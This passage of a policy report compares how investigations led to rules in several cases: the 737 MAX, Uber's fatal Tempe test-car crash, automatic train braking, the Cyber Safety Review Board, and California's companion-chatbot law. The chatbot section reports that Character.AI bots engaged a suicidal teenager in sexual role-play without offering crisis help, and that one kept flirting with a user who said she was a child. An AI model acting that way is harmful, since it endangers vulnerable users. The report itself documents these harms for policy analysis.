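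Carrying out the Act has taken much longer than passing it. About two years after it became law, the FAA's acting head told senators that the agency had met more than 60% of the Act's requirements. AVweb's *Senate Committee Interviews Nolen On FAA Safety, Certification Reform* reports that some senators complained about the pace, particularly of a review of the FAA's workforce. The percentage counts small and large tasks equally. The FAA did not issue the rule on safety management systems, one of the larger tasks, until April 2024, 40 months after the Act.

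The independent review of Boeing reached its conclusions in early 2024, around the time of the Portland accident. The FAA then gave the company 90 days to produce a plan to address the reviewers' recommendations and the findings of a special audit. That October, the DOT Office of Inspector General's *FAA's Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (2024) concluded that those processes were not effective. The report covered production, whereas the MCAS failure was one of design, but the FAA oversaw both.

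In 2024, the U.S. Congress renewed parts of the 2020 Act in a wider aviation law. A year later, the FAA reported that it had updated the guidance for the risk model it uses when inspecting manufacturers. Work on the certification rules has continued into 2026. The FAA's *Recently Published Rulemaking Documents* lists a 26 June proposal to modernise the certification of transport aircraft, with a closing date of 24 September.

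The FAA's handling of newer faults on the MAX is also in dispute. In 2023, a device meant to protect the engine after an emergency such as a bird strike filled the cockpit of one aircraft and the cabin of another with smoke. The inspector general opened an investigation after people inside the FAA disagreed about the danger, and concluded in 2026 that the agency should do more, according to AviationPros' *Government Watchdog Urges FAA to Address Boeing Max Engine Issue*.

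## Uber's fatal test-car crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in self-driving mode struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. As on the 737 MAX, the design relied on a person to correct the software within seconds. The NTSB adopted its report 611 days after the crash. Uber changed its cars and procedures within nine months, but the NTSB's two recommendations to the federal vehicle regulator were still open in June 2026.

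### The last six seconds

The car, a modified Volvo, was travelling at about 44 mph on a lit road. Its sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 350 feet ahead, but the software never correctly predicted her path.

The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) explains why. The software predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and from how objects of that type usually move. Whenever it reclassified an object, it discarded the earlier positions. It generally assumed that a vehicle or bicycle would follow its lane and that an unknown object would stay still. It could predict that a pedestrian would cross outside a crosswalk, but it never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian.

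| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary, then along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and unknown object | Alternating between the next lane and stationary |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary, then along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
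| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software planned to steer around Herzberg 1.5 seconds before impact, but 0.3 seconds later it no longer could. It then held off braking for one second, a delay Uber had built in because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. The delay gave the software time to check the hazard or the operator time to take over, but the software did not alert the operator during that second. After the delay, the software was designed to brake hard only if this could avoid the collision altogether. Hard braking could no longer do so, so 0.2 seconds before impact the software sounded an alert and began to slow the car gently. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

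Without the delay, the car would still have hit her, but a rough calculation puts its speed at impact below 20 mph if the brakes had taken full effect at once. The car covered about 22 metres in the last 1.2 seconds, and at the software's maximum braking rate it needed about 27 metres to stop. The actual reduction in speed would have been smaller, because the software also limited how quickly braking could build up.

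The Volvo had its own automatic emergency braking, which was switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Uber and Volvo considered the two systems incompatible because the systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's walk with the factory system on, assuming perfect sensors. The simulated car missed her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three.

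### The operator and the company

Uber employed an operator to sit behind the wheel and take over in an emergency. She was streaming a television show on her phone, and she looked down from about six seconds to one second before the crash. The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. She had completed the same route in self-driving mode 73 times. People tend to stop paying attention to automation that usually works, a tendency the NTSB calls "automation complacency".

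Uber had made such a lapse more likely. In the autumn of 2017 it cut the crew of each car from two people to one to run more cars. Cameras filmed the operators, but managers rarely checked the recordings, and investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed hers. The division had no safety department or formal safety plan. Its head of operations also served as safety manager but had no experience in safety.

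Federal rules did not require cars to have automatic emergency braking, so Uber could lawfully test with Volvo's system off. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the Transportation Department agency that sets vehicle safety standards, had issued only voluntary guidance on self-driving cars. NHTSA invited developers to publish self-assessments covering 12 areas of safety. By the time of the NTSB's report, 16 developers had done so, while 62 held permits to test in California alone. Arizona did not require developers to apply for permission to test if a person was in the car, and the NTSB listed the state's weak oversight among the factors that contributed to the crash.

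### Changes made before the findings

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash, and a week later Arizona's governor suspended the company's right to test in the state. This interim measure applied only to Uber, and in November 2019 other developers could still test in Arizona exactly as Uber had.

Uber resumed testing in December 2018, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph. It put two operators in each car, kept Volvo's emergency braking on and removed the one-second delay. It also changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions after reclassifying it. In Uber's own simulation of the Tempe crash, a later version of the software braked more than four seconds before the point of impact and avoided Herzberg. NTSB investigators had discussed safety problems with Uber during the investigation, so the company learned about them before the report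 came out.

Pennsylvania published guidance on testing in July 2018, four months after the crash. Members of the task force that wrote it told the NTSB that the events in Tempe had significantly influenced them. Under the guidance, developers should plan for inattentive operators and, above 25 mph, use a second operator or provide extra training. Permits are voluntary, but all six developers testing in the state had one by November 2019. The guidance is the clearest case of the crash changing a government's policy, and it came 16 months before the NTSB made any recommendations.

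### What the NTSB can do

Congress established the NTSB in 1967 and separated it from the Transportation Department under a 1974 Act, so it can criticise the department's agencies. It can compel evidence, but it also usually makes the organisations involved parties to the investigation so that they contribute technical knowledge. In the Tempe case, the parties were Uber, two Volvo companies and Arizona's transportation department. Litigants cannot use any part of an NTSB report as evidence in a civil claim for damages, which gives companies one less reason to withhold information.

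Investigators still depend partly on the manufacturer for data. Uber supplied a full playback of what its sensors had recorded. But according to NTSB (2021), a letter to NHTSA, the standard data recorder in other crashes involving automated cars did not show whether the automation was on, so investigators needed the manufacturer's help to find out.

Homendy, then a board member, told Congress that the NTSB "does not promulgate operating standards". But federal law requires the Secretary of Transportation to answer each NTSB recommendation to the department in writing within 90 days and say whether the department will adopt it in full, in part or not at all. The NTSB had no deadline for its own report like aviation's 12-month target.

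### The six recommendations

The NTSB made six recommendations. Its 2021 letter gives their official status 14 months after the report.

| Recipient | What the NTSB asked for | Status in February 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| NHTSA | Require anyone testing self-driving cars on public roads to submit a safety self-assessment | Open, unacceptable response |
| NHTSA | Evaluate the self-assessments, including how developers monitor operators | Open, unacceptable response |
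| Arizona | Require an application with a plan for managing risk | Open, awaiting response |
| Arizona | Have experts review applications before granting a permit | Open, awaiting response |
| American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators | Tell states about the crash and encourage them to adopt such a process | Closed, acceptable action |
| Uber | Finish setting up a safety management system | Open, acceptable response |

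The NTSB sent NHTSA its recommendations on 11 December 2019 and asked for a reply within 90 days. NHTSA (2020) replied after 86 days that it was not aware of any consensus among developers on how to judge the safety information in a self-assessment, and that it considered the voluntary approach "the best and quickest way" to advance transparency and safety. It asked the NTSB to classify its response as acceptable, but the NTSB declined.

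NHTSA's argument is a version of the evidence dilemma. It is partly persuasive against the second recommendation, since an agency cannot easily grade reports without agreed criteria. It is less persuasive against the first, because NHTSA could require self-assessments without agreed criteria, and the reports could have helped it develop some. The NTSB accepted that standards for finished self-driving cars would be difficult to write, but thought NHTSA's own 12 areas were enough of a basis for overseeing tests.

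Both recommendations were still on NHTSA's list of open items in June 2026, six and a half years after the report. Uber sold its self-driving division to another developer, Aurora, in January 2021. Some companies now run cars with nobody behind the wheel. The advice about monitoring operators no longer fits those companies, but a requirement to submit a safety plan would still apply.

### The order to report crashes

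On 29 June 2021, 1,199 days after Herzberg's death, NHTSA ordered companies to report crashes involving automated vehicles. The order went to 108 companies and was to last an initial three years, according to Inside Global Tech's *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Automated Vehicle Crash Reporting* (2021). It covers self-driving systems and "Level 2" driver assistance, in which the car steers and controls its speed but the driver must keep watching the road. Companies had to report the most serious crashes within a day of learning of them. NHTSA used its existing power to demand information, so it did not need a new statute or safety standard.

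An amendment that August changed little except how companies filed reports. A second followed in 2023, and a third, issued in April 2025, relaxed the order. NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*, a filing to renew the order, explains that companies now have five days to report a serious crash. They no longer have to report some minor self-driving crashes, such as those in which another car runs into theirs and causes less than $1,000 of damage. NHTSA estimates that the order now takes companies about 19,200 hours a year, down from 31,300. It argues that the earlier one-day limit forced them to keep staff on call at weekends, while its own follow-up often took several days to begin. The trade seems reasonable if companies keep telephoning the agency about the worst crashes, as NHTSA reports that most do.

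The order is still temporary. NHTSA once planned to propose a permanent rule, according to Mondaq's *NHTSA to Propose Rule Codifying Crash Reporting Requirements for Automated Driving*, but in 2026 it asked to extend the order for another three years.

The order is hard to trace to the Tempe investigation. The NTSB had asked for safety plans before a test, whereas the order collects reports after a crash. In its filing, NHTSA justifies the order by its duty to find defects and does not cite Tempe as a reason. The acting head of NHTSA said in 2021 that the data would "quickly help identify safety issues". A new administration had also taken office that January.

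A closer forerunner is a recommendation the NTSB made in September 2017, after a fatal crash in Williston, Florida, involving a Tesla on Autopilot, a Level 2 system. The NTSB asked NHTSA to define a standard format for data from automated vehicles and to require manufacturers to report incidents. The order, issued 45 months later, does much of this. But the recommendation was still on NHTSA's list of open recommendations in June 2026, which suggests that the NTSB did not consider the order sufficient. The NTSB's investigations, of which Tempe was only one, probably contributed to the order.

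### Federal rules in 2026

NHTSA's recent proposals have mostly concerned equipment. In June 2026 the Transportation Department proposed to drop the requirement for brake pedals in highly automated cars (Law360, *NHTSA Floats Rule Nixing Brake Pedals In Autonomous Vehicles*). *NHTSA Proposes Cyan Lights For AVs, And Other Conveniently Tesla-Specific Changes* (Carter, 2026) describes further equipment proposals, made in October, for vehicles that only software can drive.

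Rules on how the cars drive are less advanced. The administration was developing some in July in response to road mishaps, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). The federal regulatory agenda, published by the Office of Management and Budget, lists a planned rulemaking that would begin by asking the public how to assess the safety of self-driving systems. In March 2020, NHTSA gave the lack of an agreed answer to that question as its reason for not acting.

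Congress was considering a national law before the crash. The House passed a self-driving bill in September 2017, but the Senate never voted on its own version. States have continued to write their own rules, most recently for driverless trucks (Chenoweth, 2026, *Autonomous truck deployment prompts pushback as states write rules*).

### Acceptance rates and rules in force

The NTSB has long reported that recipients act favourably on more than 80% of its recommendations, and it generally expects them to finish within three to five years. Those figures do not measure how often a finding becomes a rule, although they look much better than any in the record of British inquiries.

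An acceptance rate leaves out recommendations that are still open. In July 2019 the NTSB (2019) announced that it had closed eight recommendations. Recipients had done what it asked in four cases, done something equivalent in one and exceeded the request in another. Of the remaining two, one had not been acted on acceptably and the other had been replaced by a newer recommendation. The acceptance rate was therefore 75%, or 86% without the one that was replaced. By the same method, the rate for the Tempe recommendations in February 2021 was 100%, because the NTSB had closed only the one to the administrators' association. The association could satisfy it by informing and encouraging the states, even if none of them changed its rules.

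Recommendations that need a regulation are probably the slowest. NHTSA's list for June 2026 has 121 open recommendations. Just over half date from August 2017 or earlier, and 53 date from before 2016. The oldest, from February 1999, concerns motorcoach windows. The list overstates the usual delay because recommendations that are carried out quickly drop off it. NHTSA also says that making a rule often takes several years.

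One item on the list failed the recurrence test. After the Williston crash, the NTSB asked NHTSA to check that manufacturers prevent drivers from using Level 2 systems on roads the systems were not designed for. NHTSA replied that it had no plans to develop a method for checking this. In March 2019 another driver died in very similar circumstances in Delray Beach, Florida, and the NTSB named NHTSA's inaction as a contributing cause.

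### Automatic train braking

The NTSB's campaign for automatic train braking took half a century. In August 1969, two commuter trains collided in Darien, Connecticut, killing four people. In 1970, the NTSB urged the Federal Railroad Administration to study whether to require automatic train control. The modern version, called positive train control, tracks each train's position and speed and applies the brakes if the crew misses a signal or takes a curve too fast.

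For decades the railroad regulator considered the technology too expensive for the number of lives it would save. When the agency wrote the detailed rule in 2010, it estimated that the costs would be about twenty times the safety benefits.

Congress overrode that judgment after a commuter train ran a red signal in Chatsworth, California, on 12 September 2008 and hit a freight train. The crash killed 25 people, and the commuter train's engineer had been sending text messages. Thirty-four days later, President Bush signed a law requiring positive train control on major routes. The NTSB did not finish its investigation until January 2010, but Congress could act sooner because the NTSB had been recommending a specific remedy for years. The finding from 1970 also still applied, because trains still depended on crews noticing signals.

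The law gave railroads until the end of 2015 to equip locomotives and tracks, obtain radio frequencies and make their systems work on one another's lines, but most were not ready. Congress extended the deadline to 2018, and to 2020 for railroads that met certain conditions. The regulator announced on 29 December 2020 that positive train control was operating on all the required routes, more than twelve years after the law passed. Before then, trains that took curves too fast had derailed in Philadelphia in May 2015, killing eight people, and near DuPont, Washington, in December 2017, killing three. The NTSB concluded that positive train control would have prevented both accidents.

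## The US Cyber Safety Review Board

The Cyber Safety Review Board was meant to do for computer security what the NTSB does for transport. President Biden ordered its creation in May 2021. It completed three reviews, which took about seven months on average. The Trump administration dismissed its members in January 2025. In November 2026, two members of Congress proposed a successor that would also investigate AI.

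### How the board worked

The Department of Homeland Security launched the board on 3 February 2022, 267 days after the order. Its 15 members included officials from the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Defense Department, as well as executives from Google, Microsoft and Verizon. All of them kept their usual jobs. Robert Silvers, an under secretary at Homeland Security, chaired the board, and Heather Adkins, a security executive at Google, was deputy chair.

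The board could not compel anyone to give evidence and relied on "voluntary cooperation", according to Hanson (2026) in *Major Outages Mount as Trump-Emptied Cyber Board Sits Vacant*. It also could not choose its own cases. The president, the secretary of homeland security, or the head of the department's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) had to assign them.

The board published its reports and recommendations, but agencies had no legal duty to respond to them. The transportation secretary, by contrast, must respond to NTSB recommendations within 90 days.

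### The three reviews

| Review | Announced | Report published | Days | Recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log4j software flaw | 3 February 2022 | 14 July 2022 | 161 | 19 |
| Lapsus$ hacking group | 2 December 2022 | 10 August 2023 | 251 | 10 |
| Microsoft email intrusion | 11 August 2023 | 2 April 2024 | 235 | 25 |

These times start with the announcement of each review, so they leave out part of the investigation time. For example, the State Department noticed the Microsoft intrusion on 15 June 2023, 292 days before the board published its report. That is still less than half the 611 days the NTSB took to investigate Uber's crash in Tempe. The comparison slightly favors the board, because security companies had usually published a good deal of technical analysis before it started.

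Log4j is a free component that programs written in Java use to keep logs. In late 2021 security researchers disclosed that an attacker could take over a computer by getting it to log a particular line of text, which Log4j would treat as an instruction to fetch and run code. Many organisations did not know which of their programs contained Log4j, and one federal department spent 33,000 hours on its response. The board recommended that organisations keep accurate inventories of their software and that the government consider requiring its suppliers to list the components in their products.

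Two months later, the White House budget office told agencies to get assurances from suppliers about how they developed their software, and allowed agencies to ask for lists of the software's components. This is weak evidence of the board's influence, since Biden's 2021 order had already called for such rules. The budget office withdrew the requirement in January 2026.

The board expected vulnerable copies of Log4j to stay in use for a decade or longer. In 2024 Sonatype, a company that tracks open-source software, found that about 13% of Log4j downloads were still vulnerable versions. The board's prediction has held up because organisations are slow to replace old software.

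Lapsus$ was a loose group, some of them teenagers, who broke into Microsoft, Nvidia, Uber and other large companies in 2021 and 2022. One of their methods was "SIM swapping", in which a criminal gets a phone company to move a victim's number to the criminal's phone and then receives the login codes texted to that number. The board urged companies to stop relying on codes sent by text message. It also urged federal regulators to strengthen their oversight of how phone companies prevent SIM swaps.

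The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) adopted rules against SIM swapping on 15 November 2023, 97 days after the report. The 97 days understate how long the decision took, because the FCC had proposed the rules in September 2021, more than a year before the board began its review. The report may have helped to get them finished. In July 2024, days before phone companies were due to comply, the FCC postponed the deadline until the budget office had reviewed the paperwork.

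### The Microsoft report

The third review had the clearest effect, although it led to changes at one company rather than a new law. In May and June 2023, hackers linked to China read the email of senior US officials, including the commerce secretary. They had obtained a signing key, which Microsoft's systems use to certify that a user has logged in, and used it to forge proof of logins. Microsoft had created the key in 2016 for consumer accounts and should have retired it years before the attack. Because of a separate flaw, the key also worked on government agencies' accounts.

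The board blamed a "cascade" of avoidable errors by Microsoft and called the company's security culture inadequate. It recommended that Microsoft's chief executive and directors publish a plan and timeline for security reforms. On 3 May 2024, 31 days after the report, Microsoft announced that it would put security ahead of new features and tie part of its senior executives' pay to security goals. In June its president, Brad Smith, told a House committee that the company accepted responsibility for every issue in the report.

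The board also recommended that cloud companies provide detailed activity logs as standard. The State Department had detected the hackers partly because it paid extra for such logs. In July 2023, before the board's review began, Microsoft had agreed to give more customers the logs. Like Uber, it made some of the changes well before the findings came out.

The board also found that Microsoft had misinformed the public about the cause. In September 2023 the company published an explanation of how the hackers had probably obtained the key. In November it told the board that this explanation was inaccurate, but it did not correct the public version until 12 March 2024, after the board had asked about it repeatedly. The board never established how the hackers got the key, but without its review other companies might have spent years guarding against the wrong failure.

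### The case the board never took

Biden ordered the board to start with the SolarWinds attack. In 2020 Russian intelligence officers had hidden malicious code in updates to network software made by SolarWinds, a Texas company, and used it to enter at least nine federal agencies and about 100 companies. The board was supposed to make recommendations within 90 days of its creation.

The board never reviewed the SolarWinds attack. By February 2022, 14 months after its discovery, officials thought that government and private investigators had already studied it closely and that Log4j was more urgent. Log4j was newer, and attackers were still exploiting it. The board could have reviewed SolarWinds later, but the department assigned it Lapsus$ instead.

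ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, argued in 2024 that skipping a review of the SolarWinds attack had done harm, because a full public review might have exposed Microsoft's security problems well before the 2023 intrusion. After getting in through SolarWinds, the Russian hackers had exploited a weakness in a Microsoft login product. A Microsoft engineer said he had warned the company about that weakness for years.

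In both attacks, hackers used stolen keys to forge proof of logins. The keys used in 2020 were stolen from Microsoft's customers, while the one used in 2023 was Microsoft's own. A SolarWinds review would probably have drawn attention to how organisations protect such keys, but it is much less certain that it would have led Microsoft to retire the 2016 key.

### Disputes over the board's design

Even people who wanted a stronger board thought it was important. At a U.S. Senate hearing in January 2024, Tarah Wheeler, who runs the security company Red Queen Dynamics, said the board "should be a critical line in our defenses" against cyberattacks by the Chinese and Russian governments.

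Much of the argument over the board was about how it could get evidence. A company with something to hide could refuse to cooperate, or answer only the questions it liked. In 2023 the Biden administration asked Congress to make the board permanent and give it limited subpoena power, but Congress did neither. Opponents of subpoenas argue that companies speak more freely when they take part voluntarily. Microsoft cooperated with a review that turned out to be very critical of it, which gives this view some support, but the company sells a great deal to the federal government and could hardly have refused. The NTSB's record also suggests that an investigator with subpoena power can still get companies to cooperate.

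Conflicts of interest were harder to avoid, because the people who understood the incidents best often worked for the companies involved or their competitors. Adkins stepped aside from the Microsoft review because Google competes with Microsoft, and another member took over as deputy chair. Andrew Garbarino, the New York Republican who chairs the House Homeland Security Committee, thought this was not enough. In 2025 he asked the department to review the board's structure before re-forming it, warning that "there is currently no accountability mechanism to prevent conflicts of interest", as Hanson reports. Recusal addresses the obvious conflicts, but each one deprives the board of some of the industry knowledge that justified having company executives on it. The government members had a conflict too, since the board also had to assess agencies' own responses to an attack.

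The choice of cases also depended on officials who might prefer to avoid some subjects. SolarWinds is the usual example of a gap in the board's reviews, but accidents are another. The board's charter covered events that harmed the security or availability of computer systems, whether or not anyone had attacked them, but none of its completed reviews concerned an accidental outage. It did not review the faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers in July 2024. This gap matters a good deal for AI because an AI system can cause harm without being attacked.

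### The dismissals

In December 2024 the board began reviewing Salt Typhoon, a China-linked group that had broken into US telecommunications networks. On 20 January 2025, the day President Trump took office, the Department of Homeland Security ended the memberships of all its advisory committees, including the board. The department said it did this to save money.

Four Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Ron Wyden, Richard Blumenthal and Elissa Slotkin, asked the department that May to bring the board back. They called the board vital to national security, according to ExecutiveGov's *Senators Call for Reestablishment of Cyber Attack Investigation Group*. By November 2026, the department had not announced any new members.

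Regulators had to make decisions about Salt Typhoon without the board's findings. Days before the change of president, the FCC ruled that phone companies had a legal duty to secure their networks against unlawful access. That November, the commission's new majority reversed the ruling, arguing that it was unlawful and ineffective and that companies had already improved their security voluntarily. An independent report on how the hackers got in could have helped test that argument.

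The lack of a board became more noticeable in November 2026, when several large systems failed within six days. Microsoft's email service had problems for most of a day. The FAA stopped departures nationwide after instability spread across 17 of its 22 en route control centres. Airlines and other operators cancelled about 12,462 flights, though not all because of the stop. The National Security Agency's classified network also went offline. Officials have not tied any of these failures to hackers, and no federal agency has published an account examining them together.

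In its own preliminary report, Microsoft blamed a defect introduced in July, a surge in traffic, and nearly 14% of capacity already being offline. That explanation may well be right, but the company's explanation of the 2023 intrusion also seemed plausible, and it took an outside board to get it corrected.

### The ROOT CAUSE Act

Representatives Morgan Luttrell (R-Texas) and Ritchie Torres (D-New York) introduced the ROOT CAUSE Act on 17 November 2026. The bill would create a National Cyber and AI Investigations Board inside CISA to find the root causes of incidents and recommend ways to prevent similar ones. DiMolfetta reports that lawmakers were also proposing safeguards for the AI agents that federal agencies use.

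The bill would give the new board a firmer legal basis than the old one, which the homeland security department could empty in a day because no statute required it to keep the board running. Silvers, who now works at a law firm, says the bill would "mandate these reviews by law". But a statute might not be enough to protect the board. In January 2025 the administration also dismissed three members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which is established by statute, and left it without enough members to make decisions. A new investigator could also have too few members to work if a president refused to fill its seats.

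Mandatory reviews would also reduce the discretion that let officials choose not to review SolarWinds. How much they reduce it would depend on which incidents trigger a review. A narrow definition could exclude accidents again, while a broad one could give the board more cases than it could finish quickly. Adding AI to the board's remit is a clear improvement because the old charter did not cover AI incidents that were not also cyber incidents.

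The board's independence is more doubtful. CISA orders federal agencies to fix security flaws and advises companies on how to defend themselves, so a board inside CISA could end up investigating the agency itself. The NTSB avoids this problem because it is separate from the Transportation Department.

The bill's stated purpose does not specify who would sit on the board, whether it could compel evidence, how soon it would have to report, or whether agencies would have to respond to its recommendations. Requiring agencies to respond might shorten decision time the most, because the old board already reported fairly quickly, but nobody had to explain what happened to its 54 recommendations.

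In September 2026, Ed Markey, a Democratic senator from Massachusetts, made a rival proposal for an independent Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations with the power to subpoena evidence. The board would examine AI-driven cyberattacks and oversight failures at companies such as OpenAI, according to *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks* (Johnson, 2026). Markey's bill lacks the advantage of a Republican sponsor.

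Both bills are in committee and will lapse if Congress does not pass them before its term ends on 3 January 2027. Their sponsors would then have to introduce them again. Silvers says many people in cybersecurity hope the new Congress will take up the Luttrell and Torres bill.

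## Companion chatbots and a law prompted by lawsuits

The United States has no permanent investigator for AI failures, but California has still regulated companion chatbots, which are AI systems that talk like a person and can keep up a relationship with a user over many conversations. The governor signed the law in October 2025, 593 days after the death of a 14-year-old user. The NTSB took 611 days just to report on Uber's crash in Tempe.

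### From a death to a law

Sewell Setzer III, who lived in Florida, died by suicide on 28 February 2024. He had spent months talking to chatbots on Character.AI, an app where users create characters and chat with them. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its two founders and Google, which had licensed the technology. Garcia (2025), in *Testimony of Megan Garcia*, told a US Senate subcommittee that she was the first person in the country to sue an AI company for wrongful death over a suicide.

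| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 28 February 2024 | Sewell Setzer dies |
| October 2024 | His mother sues |
| January 2025 | State senators Steve Padilla and Josh Becker introduce SB 243 |
| 21 May 2025 | A federal judge lets most of the lawsuit proceed |
| September 2025 | California's legislature passes SB 243; federal regulators order seven companies to supply information |
| 13 October 2025 | The governor signs SB 243 |
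| 25 November 2025 | Character.AI's own deadline for ending open-ended chats with under-18s |
| 1 January 2026 | SB 243 takes effect |
| 7 January 2026 | A court filing discloses a settlement |
| 12 October 2026 | Character.AI files for bankruptcy |
| 1 July 2027 | The duty to send the state annual reports begins |

Tech.co's *Landmark California Bill Is First in Nation to Regulate AI Chatbots* mentions two reasons the bill gained attention as it moved through the legislature: the death in April 2025 of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had discussed suicide with ChatGPT, and news of internal Meta documents that reportedly showed a chatbot having "romantic" conversations with children. Although the title calls California's bill the first, New York had enacted similar provisions earlier that year, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* (2025).

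The law has no decision time because no official findings preceded it. Its start-up time was 80 days for most duties and will be 626 days for the annual reports.

### What took the place of an investigation

Legislators relied on court filings, parents' testimony and journalism. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Companion chatbots* (2025), an analysis for the bill's first hearing, describes two cases of harm to teenagers, both taken from news coverage of their families' lawsuits. It also quotes two sources closer to research: an article reporting its writers' analysis of a million ChatGPT logs, in which sexual role-play was the second most common use, and an OpenAI report that some early testers had used language suggesting attachment to its model. Neither source concerned suicide, and OpenAI treated its observation as a reason for further study.

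Garcia testified at several state hearings, according to Senator Padilla's office. Fortune (2025) describes a test in which a Character.AI chatbot kept flirting with a journalist after she told it, falsely, that she was a child. Character.AI removed that chatbot and others her outlet had flagged.

A lawsuit can uncover some of what an inquiry would, because a court can force a company to hand over records, but the public may never see them. Garcia's lawyers read the last messages her son wrote, but she could not, because Character.AI claimed they were trade secrets. After the Tempe crash, by contrast, the NTSB published what Uber's software had calculated in each of the last few seconds before impact.

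The main ruling in Garcia's case did not settle what had happened either. Judge Anne Conway was deciding Character.AI's motion to dismiss, which tests only whether the claims could succeed if the allegations were true. The company argued that the First Amendment protects what chatbots produce. Conway said she was "not prepared" to treat the output as speech "at this stage", according to an Associated Press report republished by MTSU, but she let the company invoke its users' right to receive it. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, on Eric Goldman's blog, criticised her for avoiding the question. Whether the output counts as speech matters for future rules because a state has much less freedom to regulate speech than product design.

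In January 2026, before the case reached trial, the defendants settled with Garcia and with the families in four other cases, as Duffy reported in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*. They did not disclose the terms, and the filings contain no admission of liability, according to Nolan (2026), in *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*. No court decided whether the chatbot had contributed to her son's death, whereas the sub-postmasters' lawsuit over Horizon ended with a public judgment on the software.

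### What the law requires

The table lists the main duties in the Act, the California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), with the evidence relevant to each.

| Duty of the chatbot's operator | Protects | Evidence behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Maintain and publish a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content, including referrals to crisis services | All users | Garcia's account of a chatbot that gave no referral |
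| Disclose that the chatbot is not human if a reasonable person would be misled | All users | Reports of emotional attachment |
| Remind the user at least every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot is not human | Known minors | Reports of heavy use |
| Take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images and against telling a minor to engage in sexual conduct | Known minors | Messages filed in Garcia's lawsuit |
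| Warn that companion chatbots may not suit some minors | All users | General concern about children |
| Report crisis referrals and protocols to the state each year | All users | None needed, since the reports are meant to supply evidence |

Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

The crisis protocol has the strongest basis. Garcia testified that when her son confided suicidal thoughts, the chatbot never told him to talk to a person who could help, and that the platform had no way to alert an adult. Chat records can confirm or refute such a claim, and a company can fix the omission regardless of what else contributed to the death. The lawsuit did not establish that a referral would have saved him.

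The three-hour reminder has weaker support. Neither the committee's analysis nor the one prepared for the final vote explains why the interval is three hours. Garcia cited public reports that Character.AI's users spent an average of more than two hours a day on it, but even someone who split four hours between two sessions might never see the reminder.

The clause on sexual content is narrower than the harm Garcia described. It covers images and direct statements that a minor should engage in sexual conduct, but her son's chatbot engaged in sexual role-play in text, much of which could fall outside the clause. These protections also apply only if the operator knows that a user is a minor, and the law does not require operators to check ages, although some news reports said it did.

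### How the bill changed, and who objected

The March 2025 draft of the bill would have required independent audits. It would also have required operators to take reasonable steps to stop chatbots from encouraging heavier use, and to count how often users expressed suicidal thoughts and how often chatbots raised the subject themselves. All of these requirements were gone by September. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *Companion chatbots* (2025) records that amendments had "significantly" narrowed the bill. The Assembly passed it by 59 votes to 1.

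The remaining count, of crisis referrals, will be hard to interpret. If an operator reports 10,000 referrals one year and 20,000 the next, its users may be in greater distress, it may have gained more users, or its software may have become better at detecting distress. A count of how often chatbots brought up suicide would have been more informative about the product.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, accepted that the state probably has a compelling interest in preventing suicide, but argued that the crisis protocol was too vague and regulated speech by its content. Its other main objection was to the restriction on encouraging heavier use. The analysis for the final vote still quoted that objection, although legislators had already removed the restriction. TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce considered the reminders an unnecessary burden on general-purpose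 models. The final version partly met their complaint by exempting more kinds of product, such as some video-game bots and stand-alone voice assistants, and by limiting the regular reminders to users known to be minors.

The bill lost some supporters because of those concessions. Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, had written in support in April, but by October it was among the groups opposing the bill over "industry-friendly exemptions", according to SiliconANGLE (2025). The legislature had also passed a stricter bill, AB 1064, which would have kept many companion chatbots away from children, but the governor vetoed it. Garcia welcomed the weaker law: "Finally, there is a law that requires companies to protect their users".

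### The federal study

In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer-protection law, ordered Character.AI, OpenAI, Meta, Instagram, Snap, xAI and Google's parent company to supply information about their chatbots. The FTC used its power to conduct studies that have no specific law-enforcement purpose. The questions in FTC (2025) cover how the companies test for harm before and after release, how they enforce age limits and how they make money from users' attention. California's legislators voted on SB 243 without answers to any of these questions.

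The FTC had published no findings by early December 2026. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said in June that he expected to release the report "sometime next year", according to MLex (2026). That would be quick for the agency, which usually takes about five years to complete such a study. Ferguson had limited the study to seven companies because he did not want the report to describe an industry that had since changed. One of the seven is now bankrupt.

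Ferguson hopes the report will help legislators, whose debates still center on anecdotes and high-profile incidents. He also wants to understand the market before bringing enforcement cases. Studying the market first is a reasonable way to avoid bad cases, but if California had done the same before legislating, it would have had no rule before 2027.

### Character.AI's restrictions and bankruptcy

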